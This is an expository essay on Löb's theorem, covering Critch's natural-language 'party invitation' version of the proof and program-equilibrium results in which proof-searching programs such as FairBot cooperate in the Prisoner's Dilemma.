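# Andrew Critch's Löbian party invitations and self-fulfilling cooperation

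## What Löb's theorem says

In 1955, Martin Löb published a theorem about systems of formal proof. Roughly, if such a system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", then it can prove p. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, restated the theorem's proof in plain English in *Löb's theorem for implicit reasoning in natural language* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. In his example, a party host writes to a guest, "If you're implicitly invited to the party, then you're invited", and the guest works out from that line alone that they are invited. Here "you're invited" replaces p and "implicit" replaces "provable".

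The same theorem explains how two computer programs that read each other's code can end up cooperating. These arguments all depend on a few assumptions about proof, which are easiest to see in arithmetic, where logicians first wrote them down.

### Proofs about proofs

A formal proof system consists of axioms and rules for getting new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. Checking a proof takes no judgement, so a computer can do it. The standard example of a proof system is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms are basic facts about the whole numbers, such as x + 0 = x, together with induction. Induction is the principle that if something holds for zero, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every whole number. Logicians write ⊢ p to mean that the system in use proves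 the sentence p. In PA, for example, ⊢ 1 + 1 = 2.

PA's sentences are only about numbers. In 1931, Kurt Gödel gave every sentence its own number. If "0" gets the number 1 and "=" gets the number 2, then "0 = 0" can have the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. The first three primes mark the three places, so factorising 90 recovers the sentence. Schwarz notes in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* that the details don't matter so long as the coding is mechanical. A proof is a list of sentences, so it gets a number too. Graham Priest points out in an essay for *Inference* (2021) that this should not seem exotic now that computers store programs as strings of 0s and 1s.

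"Number n codes a proof of the sentence with code m" is then a relation between two numbers, and we can calculate whether it holds. PA has a formula for this relation, and for any particular pair of numbers, PA proves the formula if the relation holds and refutes it if not. Letting m be the code of p and adding "there is a number n such that" in front gives a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when p has a proof in PA. We write this sentence as □p and read it as "p is provable".

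Löb's theorem is hard to understand without distinguishing p, □p and ⊢ p. Let p be "1 = 0", a false claim about two numbers. Then □p is the claim that some number codes a PA proof of 1 = 0. If PA is consistent, □p is also false, but PA can't prove that it is, even though it can prove that p is false. Finally, ⊢ p is a statement about PA, made from outside the system, that PA proves 1 = 0. It is not a sentence of arithmetic.

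The theorem needs three facts about □:

- Necessitation: if ⊢ A, then ⊢ □A. PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4, so PA also proves that "2 + 2 = 4" is provable.
- Distributivity: ⊢ □(A→B) → (□A→□B). If "if 6 is even, then 36 is even" is provable, and "6 is even" is provable, then "36 is even" is provable.
- Internal necessitation: ⊢ □A → □□A. If "2 + 2 = 4" is provable, then it is provable that it is provable.

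Necessitation holds because any proof of A has a code number, and PA can verify by arithmetic that this number codes a proof of A. Distributivity holds because a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B when B is added as the last line. Internal necessitation resembles necessitation, but it is a sentence inside the system, and PA has to prove it for every A, including those that have no proof. This requires carrying out the argument for necessitation within PA, which according to Schwarz takes about a dozen tedious pages.

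The list omits two tempting principles. The first, A → □A, is missing because necessitation requires a proof of A, not just its truth, and Gödel showed that some true sentences have no proof. The second is □A → A, "if A is provable, then A is true". The host's message has this form, which is the subject of Löb's theorem.

The three rules are also not specific to provability. Halbach and Visser mention in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014) that the property "x = x", which everything has, obeys all of them. This matters for the party guest because an argument that uses only these rules, plus the self-reference described next, applies to anything that obeys them. "Implicit" can therefore replace "provable" as long as what is implicit for a guest obeys the same rules.

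As for self-reference, Löb's proof uses a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then p". In symbols, ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → p). PA has no word for "this", so the construction takes a detour. Start with a formula that has a blank in it:

> If filling the blank in formula number __ with that formula's own number gives a provable sentence, then p.

This formula also has a code number, say f. Filling its blank with f produces a sentence about the result of filling the blank in formula f with f. That result is the same sentence, so the sentence is about itself. By a general result called the diagonal lemma, the same construction works for any property PA can express.

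### The theorem and Henkin's question

Löb's theorem takes one line: if ⊢ □p → p, then ⊢ p.

The premise □p → p is a self-fulfilling conditional, in the sense that if p is provable, then p is true. The proof of Löb's theorem uses Ψ and follows the same steps as the guest's reasoning. The converse is immediate, since a system that proves p also proves any conditional that ends in p, including □p → p. So PA proves the self-fulfilling conditional only for the sentences it already proves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls "the trivial case".

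Löb's theorem came out of a question that Halbach and Visser describe as almost whimsical. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove it. In June 1952, in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a formula with code number q which expresses that formula number q is provable. He wanted to know whether the system proves this formula or leaves it undecided. The formula's meaning doesn't settle the question, because the formula is true if provable and false if not, and neither answer leads to a contradiction.

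Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on how one writes "provable" in arithmetic. A simplified version of his trick, suggested by Henkin, uses the formula "x is provable, and x is not formula number q", where q is the number of the sentence that says this about q. That sentence requires q to differ from q, so PA refutes it. Since PA doesn't prove formula q, the altered definition still picks out exactly the provable sentences. In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that such formulas don't express provability, even if they cover the same sentences. Judging by the three rules, I think he was right, because Kreisel's altered formula breaks distributivity.

 

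*Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) showed that Henkin's sentence, H, is provable for every formula that obeys the rules. Since ⊢ H ↔ □H, we have ⊢ □H → H, and Löb's theorem then gives ⊢ H. Löb had lectured on the result at the 1954 International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam. An earlier draft of the paper dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and a footnote in the published version credits the anonymous referee with the general statement. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

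### Why the result is surprising

If PA's axioms are true, then whatever PA proves is true, so every conditional of the form □p → p is true. But as Priest stresses, Löb's theorem implies that even a strong system can prove such an obvious truth about itself only if it can prove p.

If PA proved "if 1 = 0 is provable, then 1 = 0", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 1 = 0 and be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove this conditional. But PA does prove that 1 is not 0, and given that, the conditional is equivalent to "1 = 0 is not provable", which is the claim that PA is consistent. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, announced in 1931, and it follows from Löb's theorem in a few lines.

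If PA is consistent, it also cannot prove of any sentence X that X has no proof. Suppose it did. A conditional whose "if" part is false holds automatically, so PA would prove □X → X. Löb's theorem would then give X, and necessitation would give □X, contradicting the proof that X has no proof. *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable* (Boolos, 1994) extends this conclusion to all of mathematics: unless math is "a lot of bunk", it contains no proof that any claim lacks a proof. PA can also fail to prove □p → p when p is true. The strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a statement about colourings of finite sets, is true, but PA cannot prove it, so PA cannot prove "if it is provable, then it is true" either.

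PA cannot get from □(1 = 0) to 1 = 0. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* traces the problem to the phrase "there is a number". PA's axioms fit the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also fit structures with extra, "nonstandard" numbers beyond all of those. In such a structure, the number that codes a "proof" of 1 = 0 may be nonstandard, and the "proof" may have infinitely many steps, so nobody could ever write it down.

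### A prohibition and a tool

On the negative reading, Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs. If the system can't prove a sentence p, it also can't prove "if p is provable, then p is true." Halbach and Visser recount that Gödel had remarked in 1933 that no consistent system containing arithmetic can prove this conditional for every sentence, and had given a contradiction as the example. Löb's theorem extends the failure to every sentence the system can't prove. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, suggested that this might be an issue for AIs that modify themselves. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's version for agents, in which an agent can prove that another agent's conclusions will be true only if the other agent reasons with a strictly weaker system.

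Adding the missing conditional as an axiom helps only partly. If we add "if PA proves 1 = 0, then 1 = 0" to PA, the enlarged system proves that PA is consistent, but it is a new system with new proofs, and it can't prove its own consistency. Schwarz repeats this step for set theory through an endless series of ever stronger systems. If the new axiom is instead worded to cover the enlarged system's own proofs, including those that use the axiom, then Löb's theorem applies and the enlarged system proves 1 = 0.

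By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if p is provable, then p" also proves p. This is a disaster if p is false, but if somebody can make p true, proving this self-fulfilling conditional is a way of getting p. Critch's informal version in *Open technical problem* is that if agents believe that believing a prophecy would make it come true, then they will believe it.

The two readings express the same theorem, but one starts from a p without a proof and the other from a conditional with a proof. Within pure arithmetic, the positive reading seems to have little use, since PA proves the conditional only when it can prove p. The reading becomes useful when someone can supply the conditional. A programmer can do so by writing a program that acts on the proofs it finds, which is how Critch (2016) used the theorem to get cooperation between programs. A host can also do so, because the host decides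 who is invited.

In PA, "if A, then B" means only "not A, or B", so the theorem doesn't require a proof of p to bring p about, although the prophecy wording suggests it does. The conditional must be provable, not merely true. For example, "If 1 = 0 is provable, then 1 = 0" is true if PA is consistent, but it doesn't follow that 1 = 0. Similarly, a host who would honour any implicit invitation but never tells the guest so gives the guest no premise to reason from.

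## The invitation, line by line

Critch posted the party example on 1 January 2023. Earlier papers had used Löb's theorem to show how cooperation and defection can emerge among formally defined agents. Critch wanted to know whether something similar "can, will, or should arise" among AI systems that reason in ordinary language, which required a version of the argument without arithmetic. Critch predicted that AI systems would plausibly soon be able to complete such arguments themselves, and today's systems can.

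Invitations suit the purpose because people already write self-referential ones. "You are hereby invited" means that this sentence itself invites you. Critch got the point from Ben Pace's comment under *Open technical problem*. He credited the comment with about a quarter of the inspiration for the post.

In Critch's sense, a statement is implicit for you if it follows by deduction from things you know. This includes the things you know outright, because every statement implies itself. One reader of a draft complained that people normally use "implicit" for what nobody has said. Critch replied that people mostly use "mammal" for animals other than humans, and humans are still mammals. The wide sense also keeps the rules from the previous section valid. If "implicit" excluded whatever the host had stated, distributivity would fail, because B could follow from two implicit premises and still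 not be implicit, only because the host had also stated it.

### From the message to the invitation

Let p be "you're invited to the party". Then □p means "you're implicitly invited", and the host's message is □p → p. The guest puts the message aside for a moment and considers a sentence Ψ, without assuming that it is true or implicit:

> If this sentence is implicit, then you're invited to the party.

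PA has to use code numbers to form a self-referential sentence like this, but English can use the word "this". Unpacking the sentence gives a longer one: "You're invited if the sentence 'If this sentence is implicit, then you're invited' is implicit." The inner "this sentence" still refers to the short sentence in quotation marks, so the long and short versions mean the same thing. Critch asks readers to stare at the two versions for a full 60 seconds. The argument then runs as follows.

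| Line | In English | In symbols | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ψ means the same as "if Ψ is implicit, then you're invited". | Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → p) | Meaning of "this sentence" |
| 1 | If Ψ is implicit, then you're implicitly invited. | □Ψ → □p | Line 0 and the three rules (proof below) |
| 2 | If you're implicitly invited, then you're invited. | □p → p | The host's message |
| 3 | If Ψ is implicit, then you're invited. | □Ψ → p | Lines 1 and 2, chained together |
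| 4 | If this sentence is implicit, then you're invited. | Ψ | Line 3, repackaged using Line 0 |
| 5 | Ψ is implicit. | □Ψ | Necessitation, applied to Line 4 |
| 6 | You're invited. | p | Lines 3 and 5 |

The odd step is from Line 4 to Line 5. At Line 4 the guest has deduced Ψ, a conditional whose "if" part is that Ψ follows from what the guest knows. Deducing Ψ therefore also establishes its "if" part, and the invitation follows.

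Line 1 is the only line that needs a proof of its own. Suppose that Ψ is implicit, or □Ψ.

1. It is then implicit that Ψ is implicit (□□Ψ), by internal necessitation. The guest can tell that something is implicit by working through the steps that lead to it.
2. It is also implicit that if Ψ is implicit, you're invited (□(□Ψ → p)). Line 0 holds by meaning alone, so necessitation makes it implicit, and distributivity then leads from Ψ to its unpacked version.
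3. Distributivity applied to these two results gives □p.

So □Ψ implies □p, which is Line 1. The seven lines become a complete proof of Löb's theorem if you replace "implicit" with "provable" and "you're invited" with any sentence of arithmetic. The only extra step is using the diagonal lemma to obtain Ψ in Line 0.

### What follows without the host

Lines 0 and 1 don't use the host's message. In a companion post, Critch presented this part of the proof separately as Löb's Lemma: if ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → p), then ⊢ □Ψ ↔ □p. In party terms, Ψ is implicit exactly when the invitation is implicit.

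Line 1 is the left-to-right half. The other half starts from the fact that if you're invited, then "if Ψ is implicit, you're invited" is true whatever Ψ is. By Line 0, this means p → Ψ, and necessitation and distributivity turn that into □p → □Ψ. The proof of Löb's theorem doesn't use this half, but it supports Critch's intuition that, for someone writing proofs, Ψ has no content except p.

Ψ can be true when p is false, for example when p is "1 = 0". Since 1 isn't 0, "if this sentence is provable, then 1 = 0" amounts to "this sentence is not provable", which is the sentence Gödel used. By the lemma, PA proves Ψ only if it also proves 1 = 0. So if PA is consistent, it proves neither Ψ nor p, and Ψ is true because it is not provable.

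The same can happen to somebody who gets no message and has no other grounds for an invitation. Ψ isn't implicit for them, so the conditional "if this sentence is implicit, then you're invited" is true by default, but they aren't invited.

### Santa Claus and the missing step

Ψ resembles the paradoxical sentence C: "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Some medieval logicians knew paradoxes of this kind, but the modern versions go back to Haskell Curry, who published one in 1942 in terms of properties rather than truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) sets out the truth version, which takes only a few steps.

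Suppose C is true. Then things are as C describes, so if C is true, Santa Claus exists. We supposed that C is true, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown, without assuming anything, that if C is true, then Santa Claus exists. That statement is C itself, so C is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

Löb's 1955 paper includes a version of the argument about truth. It credits this version to the referee, Henkin, who noticed that the method of the proof also gives "a new derivation of paradoxes in natural language". The Open Logic Project's *Löb's Theorem*, part of a free textbook on logic, starts with the argument that Santa Claus exists and replaces "is true" with "is derivable" to get Löb's proof.

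That replacement matters because we can always go from "A is true" to A and back, whereas with provability we can go from a proved A to □A but can't generally go from □A back to A. Supposing that C is true gives us Santa Claus, but supposing that Ψ is implicit gives us only an *implicit* invitation, so the argument stops one step short of p.

The missing step is □p → p, and the host's message supplies it for a single p. Curry's argument then works for that p, a conclusion the host is happy to have proved.

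Most logicians respond to Curry's paradox by giving up the principle that "A is true" and A are always interchangeable. Others keep the principle and question the logic, for example the rule of contraction, which lets us go from "if A, then if A, then B" to "if A, then B", in effect using one supposition twice. As Priest points out in the Inference essay, Löb's proof relies on contraction too. The party argument uses it in the proof of Line 1, where both the first and second steps use the supposition that Ψ is implicit. A guest who rejected contraction would need another way to get Line 1.

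### What "implicitly" has to cover

In Löb's theorem, the system itself proves □p → p. The guest instead reads it in a message, which makes "implicitly invited" ambiguous.

The host might mean "invited according to what you knew before you opened this", which would be natural if an earlier email had invited everyone's partners. Line 5 then fails, because the guest used the message to deduce Ψ, and Ψ may not follow from the earlier knowledge alone. No other argument can fix this, because the message can be true when the guest isn't invited. If the guest had no earlier grounds for an invitation and the host doesn't want them there, the "if" part of the message is false, which makes the whole message true.

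Critch made the same point about PA when answering comments on the companion post. Here X ⊢ A means that PA with X as an extra assumption proves A. X ⊢ A does not imply X ⊢ □A, because □ still refers to proofs in PA without X. Critch's example uses "1 = 0 is not provable" as both X and A. This sentence follows immediately when it is assumed, but PA alone can't prove it, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

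The proof of Line 1 must also respect this restriction. We suppose □Ψ and derive □□Ψ by internal necessitation, which is safe under any supposition because PA proves it as a conditional. Ordinary necessitation would not be safe there. If it were, we could suppose any A, conclude □A, and drop the supposition to get A → □A, the tempting principle that fails when A is true but has no proof. One commenter on the companion post avoided the issue by rewriting the proof without suppositions, as a chain of conditionals from □Ψ to □p.

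So the party argument works only if "implicitly" covers what follows from the message itself. Under Critch's definition it does, since a guest who has read the message knows what is in it. Spelled out, the host's line then becomes:

> If what you know, including this message, implies that you're invited, then you're invited.

Pace's "hereby" is important because the host's message, like Ψ, has to refer to itself. The self-reference is obvious in Ψ but easy to miss in the message because of the word "implicitly". The two readings match the two ways of adding an axiom to PA in the previous section, where an axiom about the old system's proofs was safe but one about the enlarged system's proofs triggered Löb's theorem.

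A commenter under the party post doubted that "logically derivable" is a reasonable definition of "implicit" and thought the proof depends on that definition. I think the proof clearly does depend on it. A host who uses the word more loosely is sending a different message, and the guest can't assume the three rules apply to it.

### The moon is made of cheese

Nothing in the seven lines depends on parties. Let p be "the moon is made of cheese", and the message becomes:

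> If it's implicit that the moon is made of cheese, then the moon is made of cheese.

Anyone who accepts this as known, with "implicit" covering the conditional itself, can follow Lines 0 to 6 and derive that the moon is made of cheese, even though the premise seems harmless, and even obvious to anyone who trusts their own deductions.

Each step is valid, so the problem is the premise. Before anyone accepts the conditional, nothing they know implies that the moon is made of cheese, so the conditional is true by default. Once they accept it, their premises do imply that it is. The moon still isn't made of cheese, so the conditional is now false. Nobody can *know* this conditional in the required sense, because accepting it makes it false.

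The guest's acceptance of the invitation also makes "you're invited" implicit, but here the host can keep the message true by treating the guest as invited. In this respect the message is closer to a promise than to a report. If an impostor sends the same line, the guest can make the same valid deduction and still be turned away.

*Comparing Payor & Löb*, another post about the theorem, turns this into a general method for making a desirable x true. If we can arrange for □x → x to hold provably, Löb's theorem gives □x and therefore x. The post also suggests why the cheese conditional is so tempting. In probabilistic terms, we can be nearly certain that our belief about x is accurate while giving x itself a very low probability, as most people do with the claim that the moon is made of cheese. Löb's theorem doesn't allow for this combination, so the argument doesn't degrade well under uncertainty,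 which is a problem for a guest who is only fairly sure that the host means it.

Critch's definition has a harder problem. Implicit statements follow from things you know, and what you know is true, so everything implicit is true. The guest would then learn nothing new from the host's message. Worse, if the guest may use "everything implicit is true" as one more thing they know, they can conclude that they are invited to any party, and again that the moon is made of cheese.

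The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a version of the paradox of the Knower. Take the sentence "If this sentence is knowable, then p", and assume that whatever is knowable is true and that whatever we prove is knowable. Suppose the sentence is knowable. Then it is true, and p follows. We have now proved that if the sentence is knowable, then p, which is the sentence itself. It is therefore knowable, and p follows. The argument works without a host and for any p. According to the encyclopedia, using "provable" in an informal sense leads to the same result.

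Critch writes in his post that a sentence can refer to its own implicitness without paradox if "implicit" means following from things you know. This holds provided that "implicit" means "follows from this particular set of premises" and the set doesn't include or imply the general claim that whatever follows from it is true. PA, if consistent, meets this condition because it can't prove that claim about itself. Many people, however, would readily assert it about their own knowledge.

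Priest takes this as a reason to reconsider the logic. Since "prove" means something like "establish", every conditional of the form □A → A seems true by the meaning of the word, so we should expect some axiom system for arithmetic to prove them all. Such systems exist. They prove some contradictions, though not every sentence, and Löb's proof fails in them because modus ponens, the rule that takes us from A and A → B to B, is invalid there. This seems a serious drawback for the party guest, whose last line uses modus ponens directly. Restricting what counts as implicit is less drastic, although it moves Critch's use of the word further from everyday English.

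### Taking the hint

A real guest would probably do none of this. Somebody who writes "If you're implicitly invited to the party, then you're invited" to one particular person is obviously hinting. The guest can take the hint as an implicit invitation, apply the message once, and conclude that they're invited. This gets from □p and □p → p to p without Ψ.

Critch also writes that the guest may start to wonder whether this sort of hinting amounts to an implicit invitation, and then offers the deduction to show that it does. But a guest who takes a hint is guessing why the host wrote to them, whereas Lines 0 to 6 depend only on what the message says and on the guest accepting it. If the host sent the line to everyone in the building, including a neighbour they openly dislike, that neighbour would have no reason to take it as a hint but could still deduce an invitation, as long as the host stands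 by the message.

Ψ is also an unusual sentence for a guest to think of. In *Open technical problem*, Critch had observed that human documents often refer to themselves but single sentences rarely do, and guessed that people may tolerate self-reference only in things that have enough other content. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, gave an English proof of a related result that doesn't need a self-referential sentence. The party post shows that Löb's argument can be made in English, but it offers no evidence that guests reason this way.

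Prompted by a possible misreading, Critch later added a caveat to the post that arguments in natural language are "basically never 'theorems'", since human thinking isn't perfectly rational in almost any precise sense. Even if the premises hold, someone may not be convinced of the conclusion. In PA, a sentence is provable if a proof exists, whether or not anyone writes it down, but a guest has to work through the argument and may lose patience at Line 3 or run out of time before the party.

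## Two programs that cooperate because each can prove the other will

Like the party host, a programmer can supply a self-fulfilling conditional. The usual setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, used these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

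| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises a player's own score by 1 point and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. If two self-interested players play only once and care only about the payoffs in the table, both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

Now suppose each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs C or D. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else against it faces defection and gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium, because neither player gains by submitting a different program.

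Comparing text is a fragile way to cooperate, because the two programs defect against each other if someone adds a comment to one copy or rewrites it in another language. A list of approved opponents helps only with programs that somebody thought of in advance. A program could run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if the opponent does the same, each run starts another and neither finishes.

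### FairBot against itself

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if there is such a proof and otherwise defects. As long as everything PA proves is true, no opponent can defect against FairBot and get 3, because FairBot cooperates only when the opponent provably does too.

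Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although they seem to be stuck. Each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other does, and neither has any code for going first. The proof would seem to have to show that the first finds a proof that the second finds a proof, and so on without end. Both searches would then fail, and both programs would defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first or gave a bad argument for the right answer. Critch, Dennis and Russell later asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss it in small groups, and about 95% predicted defection (*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, 2022).

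The two FairBots cooperate. Let p be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes it cooperate if p has a proof, and PA can prove this, so ⊢ □p → p. Löb's theorem then gives ⊢ p, so both programs find a proof of p and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft.

The proof is a finite argument about the code and doesn't trace the two searches, so the endless chain never arises. Like the guest's argument, it uses the sentence Ψ. FairBot's code also makes it cooperate *only* if p has a proof, so ⊢ p ↔ □p, which makes p a Henkin sentence.

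The guest has to take the host's word for the conditional, whereas FairBot's opponent can read it off the source code. The two programs also don't need to be copies. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The argument then runs:

1. The two programs' code gives □A → B and □B → A.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
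3. By line 1, if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true.
4. By Löb's theorem, A and B are both provable.

FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate this way. So do some that use different proof systems, if both systems can prove everything provable in a shared system that is strong enough for the argument. In one of Barasz and colleagues' examples, one FairBot uses a system with an axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA with an axiom that PA is inconsistent.

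A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium, since no opponent can get more than 2 against FairBot. Neither program can gain by printing D at the last moment, because a program that does so has different code, which the opponent has already read.

FairBot gives up a point against a program that always cooperates, since defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test. FairBot does defect against such a program, but PA can't prove it. FairBot defects because there is no proof that the other program cooperates, and a consistent PA can't prove that any sentence has no proof. PrudentBot therefore looks for this second proof in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, which is strong enough to provide it. PrudentBot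 cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

No program does best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with everything except that program. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and they answer "no, not yet." Their setup assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and may require an impractical amount of computation.

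### Proofs of limited length

The original FairBot can't run on a real computer because its search for a proof never ends if no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues expected versions with a limit on proof length to behave the same way. Critch proved a theorem that covers such versions and published it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

FairBot(k) searches only for proofs of at most k characters. Critch counted characters because a proof of three lines can still be too long for any computer if one of the lines is enormous. We write □_k p for "p has a proof of at most k characters". The theorem is then:

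> If ⊢ ∀k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), and f grows fast enough, then for some k̂, ⊢ ∀k > k̂, p(k).

Here ∀k means "for every whole number k", and p(k) is a statement about k, such as "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)". The premise is a self-fulfilling conditional for each k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of length f(k) or less. For FairBot(k), f(k) is k. The conclusion is that p(k) holds for every k above some threshold k̂. The theorem doesn't give the size of k̂.

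The growth condition leaves enough room for the proof. Writing k in binary takes about lg k digits (lg is the base-2 logarithm), so a billion takes 30. A proof about a particular k needs at least that many characters. The argument also requires a proof that such a proof exists, which may be longer. Let E(n) be an upper bound on the length of a proof that a given n-character proof exists. Critch required f(k) to outgrow E applied to any constant multiple of lg k. If E(n) is proportional to n, which Critch thought reasonable for practical systems, f(k) only has to outgrow lg k, as it easily does for FairBot(k).

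The proof follows Löb's, but with a length limit at each step. Ψ becomes "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g(k) is smaller than f(k). For large k, a proof of Ψ within g(k) characters leads to a proof of p(k) within f(k) characters, and the premise then gives p(k). This argument proves Ψ for all large k in a single proof of fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only about lg k characters, so for large enough k the result fits within g(k), and p(k) follows. The theorem covers all k together so that the main part of the proof doesn't grow with k.

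Two copies of FairBot(k) defect when the proof-length limit k is too small for any useful proof and cooperate once k is large enough. Even a proof that an always-defecting program will defect doesn't fit in 10 characters, though it fits easily in a billion, or around 200,000 pages.

Critch's other main result covers pairs of different programs. A program with limit k is "fair" if the proof system can prove that the program cooperates whenever there is a proof, of length at most k + G(length of the opponent's code), that its opponent cooperates with it. G is an increasing function that allows longer proofs about longer programs. If E(n) is proportional to n, G has to grow somewhat faster than linearly. For any two fair programs, there is then a threshold such that they cooperate with each other whenever both limits are above it, even if the limits differ.

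This addresses the party guest's problem of running out of time. Suppose the host writes, "If you can work out within an hour that you're invited, then you're invited." A guest who needs ten minutes to work through the argument can conclude that they're invited, but not if they have only five seconds to think. The theorem is about formal proofs, so it supports this only by analogy, but it shows that Löb's argument doesn't require unlimited time.

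A short proof can still be hard to find. Critch and colleagues used programs that try every string in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Similarly, it's much easier for a guest to check the seven lines than to come up with Ψ.

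Critch and colleagues also considered programs that act at random. Each cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. The proofs are still certain, so this doesn't help a guest who is only fairly sure that the host means what they wrote.

### Programs that defect only on proof

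In their paper, Critch and colleagues call FairBot(k) DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". Its counterpart, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects against it. For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems nicer than FairBot because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. If p(k) is the statement "CupodBot(k) defects against itself", the code again gives □_k p(k) → p(k), and the bounded theorem gives p(k).

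Critch and his coauthors suggested that institutions might behave similarly. Two organisations could inspect each other's policies and staff, then sign a document predicting that they will cooperate. If each has a policy of cooperating once it concludes that the other will, the prediction could make itself true without enforcement. But organisations that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection could start defecting once they open up. These are conjectures about institutions that behave like the programs. Barasz and colleagues had already cautioned that applying such theorems to governments and corporations would not be straightforward.

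In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked the results for FairBot and CupodBot in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the formalisation's roughly 159,000 lines, about 96,000 of which deal with the bounded form of internal necessitation. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the proof length it requires, E(n), grows in proportion to n. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a bound that grows like n¹⁶. This is enough for the theorem because (lg k)¹⁶ is eventually smaller than k, but only when k has more than 100 binary digits. "Large k" in this proof may therefore mean proof lengths that no computer could search.

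Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot, which Critch and colleagues had left open. The outcome is (D, C) for every k, meaning FairBot defects and gets 3 while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

The proof uses symmetry instead of Löb's theorem. Swapping C and D throughout FairBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, produces CupodBot. Swapping them throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length. So either both programs find their proofs or neither does. If both did, FairBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action. Both statements they were trying to prove are true, but neither has a proof within k characters.

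Critch and colleagues considered a symmetry argument but saw that it might fail, because swapping the letters in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a proof system that treats C and D alike. It has an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. They solved the problem only for this system, not for every system that the 2022 paper allows.

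They also refuted Example 5.3(a) of that paper, about a program called DIMCID ("Defect if My Cooperation Implies Defection"). DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues labelled the example "easy" and stated that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. But suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "I cooperate" is provably false, so "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is provable whatever the opponent does. DIMCID finds that proof and defects. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, so by the bounded Löb theorem it does defect against every opponent once k is large enough.

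Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, counting each program against itself. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its own length limit, that another program's search fails. For example, a program that defects only against an exact copy of CupodBot cooperates with FairBot, but only because its search for a proof that FairBot is CupodBot fails. To cooperate in return, FairBot(k) must prove in at most k characters that this search fails. Checking every possible proof would establish this, but could take far more than k characters. Whether a shorter argument exists depends on an open problem about how briefly a system can prove that none of its proofs up to a given length reaches a contradiction.

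These gaps had little effect in one simulation, in which 1,000 populations started with random mixtures of eight programs and the more successful programs spread. Two of the pairings were undecided. If FairBot is assumed not to find the proofs it needs in those pairings, all 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and if it is assumed to find them, 959 did. The result depends on which programs are included, though, and with a different set a few populations remained stuck at defection.

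### Language models that read and write strategies

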